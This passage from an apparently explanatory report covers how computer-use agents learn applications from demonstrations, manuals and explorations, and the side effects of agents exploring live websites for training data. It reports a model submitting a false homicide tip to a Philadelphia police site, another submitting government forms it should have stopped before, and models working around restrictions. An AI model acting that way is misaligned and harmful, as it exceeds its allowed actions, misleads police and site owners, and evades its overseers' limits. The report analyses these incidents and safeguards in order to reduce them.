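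The quality of the written instructions matters a lot. The team gave the same recordings to ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, which turns demonstrations into tutorials. Claude's success rate on MyPCBench fell to 34.4% with ShowUI-Aloha's output and stayed at 42.2% with Demo2Tutorial's. The team had adapted both methods to supply only text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

*UI-Mate* reports larger gains, but under easier conditions. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the share that the agent fully completed from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 OSWorld tasks that the agent had found difficult, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%. For the office tasks, each demonstration came from a stronger agent that had completed the same task. The results therefore show the value of a good worked example, but not how well an agent would adapt a person's recording to a different task.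 The team tested this on only ten tasks, using human recordings of related tasks, and found an overall gain too unstable to report as a main result.

Demonstrations can also lower scores, as they did on four of the 30 OSWorld tasks, perhaps because the agent misapplied the procedure or the recording conflicted with what was on screen.

In another test, the team gave the agent human recordings and online tutorials for ten very long tasks, mostly in Godot, a program for making video games. The average score rose from 76.8% to 81.2%, and the number of steps fell from 304 to 253. Shorter runs should mean fewer accidental presses. In the office tasks, however, the agent took more steps with a demonstration, mainly because it stopped giving up halfway.

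In one of the Godot tasks, the agent had to choose which bullet a game character fires. Without help, it changed one copy of the character in one level and considered the task complete. A demonstration showed that the change belonged in the character's reusable template. The two operations look almost identical on screen, so an agent that learned by comparing screenshots could easily have made the same mistake.

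Neither team tested notes from exploration on the same tasks. AppAgent's comparison is therefore still the most direct one, despite its age and size.

### Recording tools for ordinary users

OpenAI released a recording feature for its Codex agent on 18 June 2026, according to Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026). OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Record & Replay*, explains that Codex watches someone perform a task on a Mac and drafts a "skill", a set of reusable instructions. The skill covers when to use the procedure, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. The user can then ask for the same task with a different file or date.

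Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar feature for Claude on Macs. A recording can last about ten minutes and include spoken commentary, and the user can read the proposed skill before saving it. Neither guide gives success rates.

Reading the draft is worthwhile because a mistake in generalising from the demonstration can lead the agent to repeat a consequential action. If someone records themselves inviting a client to a calendar shared by nine colleagues and the draft keeps that client's address, the agent might invite the same client every time.

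### What a demonstration changes and exposes

A person who demonstrates a task usually knows what each control does and presses only the ones the task needs. This removes the main cause of side effects in exploration, which is pressing a control to find out what it does.

| | Agent explores a real account | Person records real work | Person writes notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to data | Whatever the agent's presses cause | Only those the work required, plus any slips | None |
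| Private data copied | Any screen the agent opens | Everything on screen, and often typing and speech | Only what the writer includes |
| Controls covered | Potentially many, including rarely used ones | Those the task needed | Those the writer knows about |
| After a major update | The agent explores again, with the same risks | Someone records again | Someone revises the text |

The second column covers demonstrations of work that the person would have done anyway. A demonstration staged for the agent can change data just as exploration does. OpenAI suggests recording tasks such as filing an expense, booking a parking space and publishing a video. Anyone who stages one of these in a real account will then have to withdraw the claim, cancel the booking or take down the video. OpenAI also recommends realistic inputs, which make leftover entries harder to recognise later. *Work2Skill* avoided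 this problem by having people demonstrate in test environments.

Recorded demonstrations raise more privacy concerns than handwritten notes. Anthropic warns users not to type passwords or show private conversations, because the recording captures everything on screen. Anthropic doesn't keep the video or audio after Claude has built the skill, but it does keep a set of screenshots until the user deletes the task.

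Leaving out sensitive parts of a recording can make it less useful. In *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5's success rate on MyPCBench fell from 48.4% to 26.6% when the keystroke log and the marks the recorder had added to its pictures were removed. But a keystroke log would also capture any typed passwords. The safest approach is probably to sign in before recording starts and use invented data where possible.

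Demonstrations also leave out much of an application. Suppose one of the nine colleagues records themselves on a Monday morning adding an event and emailing the week's schedule with the paper plane icon. The agent can learn both procedures without causing any extra email. But it doesn't learn what "Clear" does, so it may press that button later when a user asks it to empty the search box.

Spoken commentary can fill this gap with little effort. Anthropic recommends talking during the recording, because the screen doesn't show why someone skips a step. The colleague could say that "Clear" deletes the week for everybody, and the agent would get the warning without anyone pressing the button.

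Updates can make both recordings and app notes obsolete. Exploration has an advantage here because an agent can repeat it overnight in a test account without taking up anyone's time.

### Manuals and tutorials

Handwritten notes gave the best results in AppAgent's comparison. In a test by Orsini and colleagues, a short handwritten manual did about as well as the full records from TAG-Nav's automated exploration. The writer of a manual can also warn the agent about dangerous controls, and a writer who already knows what the controls do can write it without changing anything in the application.

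DroidTool relies on more technical manuals, which people wrote for each app to explain where it stores its data, what the stored values mean and how records depend on each other. For example, deleting a post in one app may also require deleting its comments and likes and correcting the totals. Neither a screenshot nor an ordinary demonstration would reliably show this.

A model used these documents to write small programs that read or change an app's data directly. With the programs that passed their tests, the agent completed 79.2% of tasks, compared with 74.7% using the screen alone, and took 6.5 steps per task instead of 8.1. This gain comes from the documents and the programs together, so it doesn't show how much the documents would help alone. An agent that could type commands but had neither the documents nor the programs completed 77.0%.

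Lee and colleagues list the human effort needed to write the documents as a limitation of the method. The programs also need direct access to the device's storage, which rules out apps that keep their data mainly on remote servers.

Online tutorials take less effort because they already exist. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a system that searches for suitable tutorial videos and uses them as guidance during a task. The paper argues that agents exploring on their own have difficulty producing complex examples because they are limited by their own ability. A video shows someone else's account, so learning from it doesn't affect the user's data.

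Tutorials exist mainly for popular software, which current models tend to know already. For the shared calendar, a colleague could write one sentence about each of the five controls in a few minutes. The agent would learn more from those five sentences than it could from careful exploration, including who receives the email that the paper plane control sends. Exploration makes more sense when an application has hundreds of functions or nobody available knows it well.

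### One exploration for many agents

When exploration is necessary, agents can share the results. If nine colleagues' agents each made 500 presses and 1% of presses were consequential, they would make 45 consequential presses on average. One shared exploration would involve an average of five, and a developer could run it in a disposable account.

Sun and colleagues built GUI-Xplore around this idea. It contains one recorded exploration for each of 312 apps, averaging about 22 minutes. The explorers tried to reach as many screens as possible instead of completing particular tasks. An agent watches the recording and then answers multiple-choice questions about the app.

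The team's own agent first finds moments when the picture's brightness changes, which usually mark the start or end of an action. It describes the screens and actions in text, groups similar screens and joins them into a map. A GPT model then answers questions from the map. The next table compares this with giving a GPT model eight frames from the video. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%.

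| Question | GPT with eight frames | The team's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is the app for? | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| What does this screen do? | 82.1% | 92.9% |
| Which steps complete this task? | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| When did this action happen? | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| In what order did these actions happen? | 28.9% | 36.5% |

The map helped most with the purpose of individual screens and hardly at all with the steps of a task, which matter most to users. In a separate test of 500 actions in 20 apps, the team's agent chose the right action 30.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the best rival, CogAgent. The two agents use different models, so the recordings may account for only part of the gap. Both rates are too low for an agent to complete long tasks reliably.

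Sharing an exploration also spreads its faults. A wrong note about "Clear" and any private data in the recording would reach all nine agents. Sun and colleagues name privacy as an obstacle to collecting more recordings. The employer could reduce both problems by exploring with a test team and having one colleague correct the notes before the other agents receive them.

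## Agents exploring live websites to produce training data

The explorers described so far learn one application so that an agent can use it later. Developers also send agents to explore many public websites and use the trajectories to train new models. People can't record nearly as many examples at a reasonable cost. Mind2Web, a well-known dataset created by crowdworkers, has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, according to *BrowserForge* (2026). The automated system in *Explorer* (2025) produced 94,000 trajectories from 49,000 web addresses.

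Exploring live websites also puts the risk on people who don't benefit from it. An employer that lets an agent explore the nine colleagues' calendar can weigh the damage against the benefit, because both affect the employer. The owner of a public website gains nothing from somebody else's training data and usually doesn't know that an agent has visited.

### How the pipeline works

Take a plumber's website with a form for requesting a quote. A typical pipeline handles it like this:

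1. **Choosing sites.** The developer takes addresses from a list of popular sites or a public archive of the web, and may remove unsuitable ones.
2. **Inventing a task.** A model looks at the homepage and writes something a visitor might want, such as a quote for fixing a leaking tap.
3. **Attempting the task.** An agent opens the site in a browser and tries to do it, while a program saves every screenshot and action.
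4. **Judging the result.** A model examines the recording and decides whether the agent succeeded.
5. **Keeping the trajectory.** Successful recordings go into the training data, and the developer discards most of the others.

On the plumber's form, the agent succeeds by sending the request. Without further rules, the pipeline therefore favours recordings in which the agent presses "Send", and the plumber spends time handling a request about a tap that doesn't exist.

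*AutoSurfer* (2026) contrasts this order with a newer one, in which the agent explores first and a model derives the tasks afterwards. Exploring first can turn up functions that a model wouldn't guess from the homepage, but the agent then acts before there is a goal for anyone to check. *AutoSurfer* also criticises earlier explorers for random or shallow exploration that misses nested menus, and works through a site's menus breadth-first instead. This should find more functions, but the agent will probably press more controls on each site.

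*SEE* (2026) separates exploring an application from producing trajectories. The agent first maps the application's screens and controls, and the program then plans trajectories over the map. A developer could in principle get many trajectories from one exploration, so the agent would not have to press some controls repeatedly.

### Which systems used live sites

The six systems below differ enormously in how many outsiders they could affect.

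| System | Live sites | Trajectories | What guided or limited the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis (2024) | None | About 1,000 | It used an Android emulator and private copies of websites |
| NNetNav (2024) | 15, plus five private copies | About 10,000 | It played an invented user, and the program ended aimless runs |
| AgentTrek (2024) | 127 | About 10,400 | It followed a written tutorial |
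| *Explorer* | 49,000 addresses | 94,000 | It pursued a task that a model refined along the way |
| InSTA (2025) | About 150,000 | About 150,000 attempts | A model removed unsuitable sites beforehand |
| Fara-7B (2025) | About 70,000 | 145,000 | It was supposed to stop before binding steps |

OS-Genesis presses controls first and has a model work out afterwards which task each press could belong to. NNetNav also names its tasks afterwards, but it explores mostly live sites. It stops a run when a model can't describe the steps so far as part of a sensible task. This saves computing time, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a plumber a fake enquiry, since sending an enquiry is a sensible task on a plumber's website.

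AgentTrek collects tutorials from the web and has an agent follow each one on the real site, at a cost of about 55 cents per successful trajectory. A tutorial gives the agent known steps to follow, but those steps can still do harm, because many tutorials end with publishing a post, placing an order or cancelling a subscription.

*Explorer* begins with a vague task and makes it more specific as the agent sees more pages. A developer who screens only the first version would approve "look at the plumber's services", which could later become "request a visit on Tuesday morning". The developer therefore has to screen the task again whenever it changes.

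InSTA started with a million popular sites and used a model to filter them down to about 150,000. In the team's tests, models were 97% accurate at recognising harmful content and 82.6% accurate at judging whether an attempt had succeeded. Screening for harmful content removes pornography and malware, but it doesn't address the danger of what an agent might submit on a page with harmless content, such as a hospital's appointment page or a police tip line.

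Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025) has the clearest rule of the six about final actions. Its tasks include shopping and making reservations, where the last step often commits someone to a purchase or booking. The agent is supposed to stop at a "critical point", a step that needs the user's personal details or permission, such as paying, booking or sending an email. ByteDance's GUI-ReWalk banned logins and messages in the goals its model wrote, but not in the random walks that came first.

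The successor, *Fara-1.5* (2026), uses both live sites and six private replicas of services that require a login. In the replicas, the agent can send an email or book a flight instead of only searching for one. Three separate checks then determine which recordings are kept: whether the agent completed the task, whether it was efficient, and whether it respected critical points.

The third check runs after the agent has finished, so any restaurant table the agent books on a live site stays booked. In *Fara-1.5*, another model plays the user and cooperates with the agent during the task. That model can supply a missing date, but if it approved a real reservation, the restaurant would be holding a table that no real person had asked for.

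Even rare failures can be numerous in a large pipeline. If one run in 1,000 made an unwanted submission, a pipeline with 145,000 runs would produce 145 of them, probably at 145 different organisations.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site that the Philadelphia Police Department launched to gather tips about unsolved homicides. The model falsely indicated on the form that the sender might have information about one of the murders listed there.

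Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports a case in which a model's job was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. These are the second and third steps of the pipeline above, regardless of how Anthropic intended to use the results.

The model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A public tip form takes no payment, deletes nothing and typically needs no account, so an agent could obey all three rules and still send a false tip. The word "destructive" is particularly weak here because it suggests deleting an account or wiping a database, whereas a false tip does harm by adding something that an investigator might believe.

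According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because the model had chosen the task itself and no rule blocked it. More likely, the people who wrote the instructions listed the dangerous actions they could think of and left this one out.

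Fortune also reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it was evidently meant to stop before submission. Adding "submit no forms" to the Philadelphia instructions would have helped, but blocking outgoing submissions in the browser would therefore have been safer.

### Detection and response

The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to the department's statement, cited in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Officers then found it in the website's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

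Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning that the model had posed as someone with knowledge of a homicide. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It also pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called on technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

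Part of the delay probably comes from how Anthropic searched for incidents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. The review first focused on cybersecurity tests, in which the models weren't supposed to have internet access. Anthropic later widened it to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allowed access, and looked for the most serious incidents before milder ones. That order is reasonable for a company worried about hacking, but a false tip can cause harm within days.

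Anthropic says the cases it has found in these categories had "minimal real-world impact". This seems right for the Philadelphia tip, though that is because it was labelled as spam. A more convincing tip on a site with weaker screening could have led a detective to question somebody.

Anthropic made several changes:

- It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably.
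- It is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.
- It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.
- It is extending the review to lower-risk transcripts, its own everyday use of Claude and the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access.

Cutting off access is the strongest of these because it works whatever the model does. According to Rijo, the new tools blocked every case in the report, but developers knew about those cases when they ran the test, and the next unwanted form may look different. Rijo also points out that Anthropic gives no figures for the number of incidents, the transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how rare the false tip was.

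### What site owners have to deal with

A false enquiry wastes the recipient's time. Suppose an agent visits 70,000 business websites and sends a made-up enquiry on 1% of them. If each of those 700 enquiries takes 15 minutes to handle, together they use up 175 hours of other people's work. Each firm loses only 15 minutes, so hardly any will complain, and the developer may never hear about it.

An agent can affect a live site even if it stops before the final step. Many ticket sites hold a seat for several minutes once a visitor reaches the checkout, and some shops do the same with scarce goods, so an agent that stops at the payment page may already have taken a seat off sale. OWASP, a foundation that catalogues threats to web applications, calls this "denial of inventory" when it is done deliberately. The effect of one agent holding one seat is trivial, but a hundred agents practising on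 the same popular concert could be a nuisance.

Agents' visits also distort a site's statistics. A plumber whose site gets 40 visitors and two requests for quotes a day converts 5% of visitors into enquiries. If agents add 20 visits and no requests, the rate appears to fall to 3.3%, and the plumber may start rewriting a page that was working well. Google Analytics leaves out known bots, but it may not recognize an agent using an ordinary browser.

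When an agent opens a page, the advertisements on it also count as seen. Advertising networks try to detect and refund invalid clicks, but they look mostly for fraud, such as many clicks from one source. A single exploratory click from a normal-looking browser is hard to recognise.

### Exploring agents and ordinary crawlers

There are good measurements for crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk for search engines or for training language models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of its page views. Bots read many obscure pages, which Wikimedia's servers have to fetch from a central data centre. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000.

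Those figures are a poor guide to exploring agents, which load far fewer pages. The 94,000 trajectories in *Explorer* come to about two per web address. Fara-7B's set contains roughly a million steps on 70,000 sites, or about 14 steps per site. Discarded attempts would raise both numbers, but even several times as many visits would be negligible for most servers. NNetNav concentrated its 10,000 trajectories on 20 sites, or about 500 each, which is modest for the large services it visited but would be a lot for a small site such as a plumber's.

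| Effect | Ordinary crawler | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | Can be severe | Usually small, unless many runs use one site |
| Visitor statistics | Often absent, because many crawlers don't run the page's scripts | Likely to count as a visitor |
| Advertising | Rarely clicks anything | May click an advertisement by mistake |
| Stock and appointments | Seldom affected | May hold or book them |
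| Enquiries and posts | Rare | Possible wherever there is a form |

No published study appears to have measured the quantities in the last four rows for exploring agents. The Philadelphia tip proves that false submissions happen, but a rate can't be estimated from one case. A developer could produce the missing figure fairly easily by counting the forms its agents submitted, since the recordings already contain every action.

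### What a site can do

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a file that lists the addresses on a site that automated programs should avoid. A site can write separate rules for each program it knows by name. The standard, RFC 9309, says these rules are not a form of access authorisation, so they work only if a program's developers choose to obey them.

Robots.txt suits agents poorly for two reasons. First, some developers treat an agent as a person's browser rather than a crawler. OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply to visits started by a ChatGPT user. That argument is reasonable when somebody has asked for a page, but a training run has no such user. Second, the file covers addresses rather than actions. The police want search engines to list their tip page so that witnesses can find it, but robots.txt cannot let a program read the form while forbidding it to press "Submit". If submissions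 go to a separate address, the site can disallow that address, but an agent's developer would have to check the file before every request, not only before opening a page.

If a site could identify an agent, it could show the agent everything but refuse its submissions or send them to a test inbox. Browsers and bots send a short text that names them, but any program can copy Chrome's. With a newer method, Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each request with a cryptographic key so that the site can verify who operates it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. Signing helps only with developers who adopt it, and a developer who wants to record what ordinary visitors see has a reason not to, since sites may treat identified agents differently.

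Sites can also make false submissions harder:

- **Confirmation by email.** The site ignores an enquiry until the sender follows a link in an email. An agent that made up an address can't do this. Genuine witnesses who want to stay anonymous can't either, so it would suit a plumber better than a tip line.
- **Puzzles for humans.** A CAPTCHA asks visitors to prove that they are people. It stops many agents, although capable models can solve some kinds, and it annoys everyone else.
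- **Hidden fields.** Many sites include a form field that people can't see and reject any submission that fills it in. This catches simple spam programs, which complete every field in the code. An agent that works from screenshots never sees the trap, so it passes just as a person would.

Terms of service often prohibit automated access altogether. An agent could read them, but a pipeline that visits tens of thousands of sites would need a model to interpret each set, and complying would rule out many of the sites. A plumber whose website has a form has probably never thought about agents, so the default matters more to them than any of these tools. At present, the form accepts any submission by default.

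### The legal position in late 2026

No court appears to have ruled on an agent that explores websites to produce training data, so the legal position has to be inferred from related cases, most of them American.

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that copying profiles anyone could view probably didn't violate the Act. Visiting the plumber's public pages therefore looks fairly safe under that law. A developer may still be bound by a site's terms, though, as a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

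Exploring logged-in areas is riskier. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, even though the customers had given permission, and an appeals court then put the order on hold. Perplexity can argue that it acts for a user who is entitled to use the account. A developer collecting training data has no such user, which is a good legal reason, in addition to the practical ones, to keep its agents out of accounts.

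Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an automated program can form a contract even if no person was aware of it at the time. A developer may therefore be bound by terms its agent accepts or orders it places. Filing a false police report is a crime in many places, but usually only if someone knows the report is false, which is hard to prove when nobody at the company knew the form existed. Civil claims for the wasted time are possible in principle, but losing a quarter of an hour would hardly justify one.

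The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act commits signatory companies to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web for training data. This plausibly covers the screenshots an exploring agent collects, since they are also training data. But the code deals with copyright, which an agent doesn't infringe by sending a false enquiry to a plumber.

### Why developers use live sites anyway

The best argument for using live sites is their variety. No team can imitate the cookie banners, broken menus, regional pop-ups and odd date pickers of 70,000 websites, and an agent trained on tidy imitations may fail on real ones. *Explorer* makes this case, arguing that agents trained on earlier synthetic data had little success in realistic online tests. *BrowserForge* also cites Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites where several agents performed worse than earlier results had suggested.

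A successful trajectory costs about 28 cents in *Explorer* and around a dollar for Fara-7B. These costs are low because the websites already exist and somebody else maintains them. The figures exclude anything the site owners lose.

Defenders could add that most visits do nothing worse than load a few pages, as any curious person might. That is hard to dispute for tasks that only look something up, but much less convincing for tasks that fill in forms. A person who asks a plumber for a quote might hire them, whereas an agent inventing example tasks never will.

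There is also growing evidence that agents can learn a good deal without live sites. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) generates artificial websites whose every state and transition is known in advance, so a program can check a trajectory without relying on a model's judgment. A small model trained on only 16,000 steps from these sites completed 27.4% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which uses real websites, compared with 5.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model of the same size without this training, and 26.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

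This doesn't settle whether artificial sites are as good as live ones for training. Fara-7B, trained on live sites, completed 73.5% of WebVoyager's tasks in Microsoft's tests. UI-TARS scored 66.4% in those tests, which differs from its score in *AutoWebWorld*, so the two sets of tests clearly differed in difficulty or scoring. Fara-7B beat UI-TARS by about seven points and the model from *AutoWebWorld* beat it by about one, but the models also had different amounts of training, which could account for the difference. The model from *AutoWebWorld*, trained on artificial sites, did less well on hard real sites, scoring only 7.3% on Google Flights.

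*Fara-1.5*'s split between live sites and replicas is probably the most practical way to limit side effects for now. Agents can learn to search, compare and navigate on live sites, where variety matters most and reading rarely hurts anyone, and learn to send, book and pay in replicas. Microsoft built its replicas to reach services behind a login, but submissions to public forms need to be simulated too. A developer could let an agent fill in a plumber's form on the live site, stop the request before it leaves the browser, and show the agent a made-up confirmation page. The plumber would receive nothing, though the last screenshot in the recording would be somewhat less realistic.
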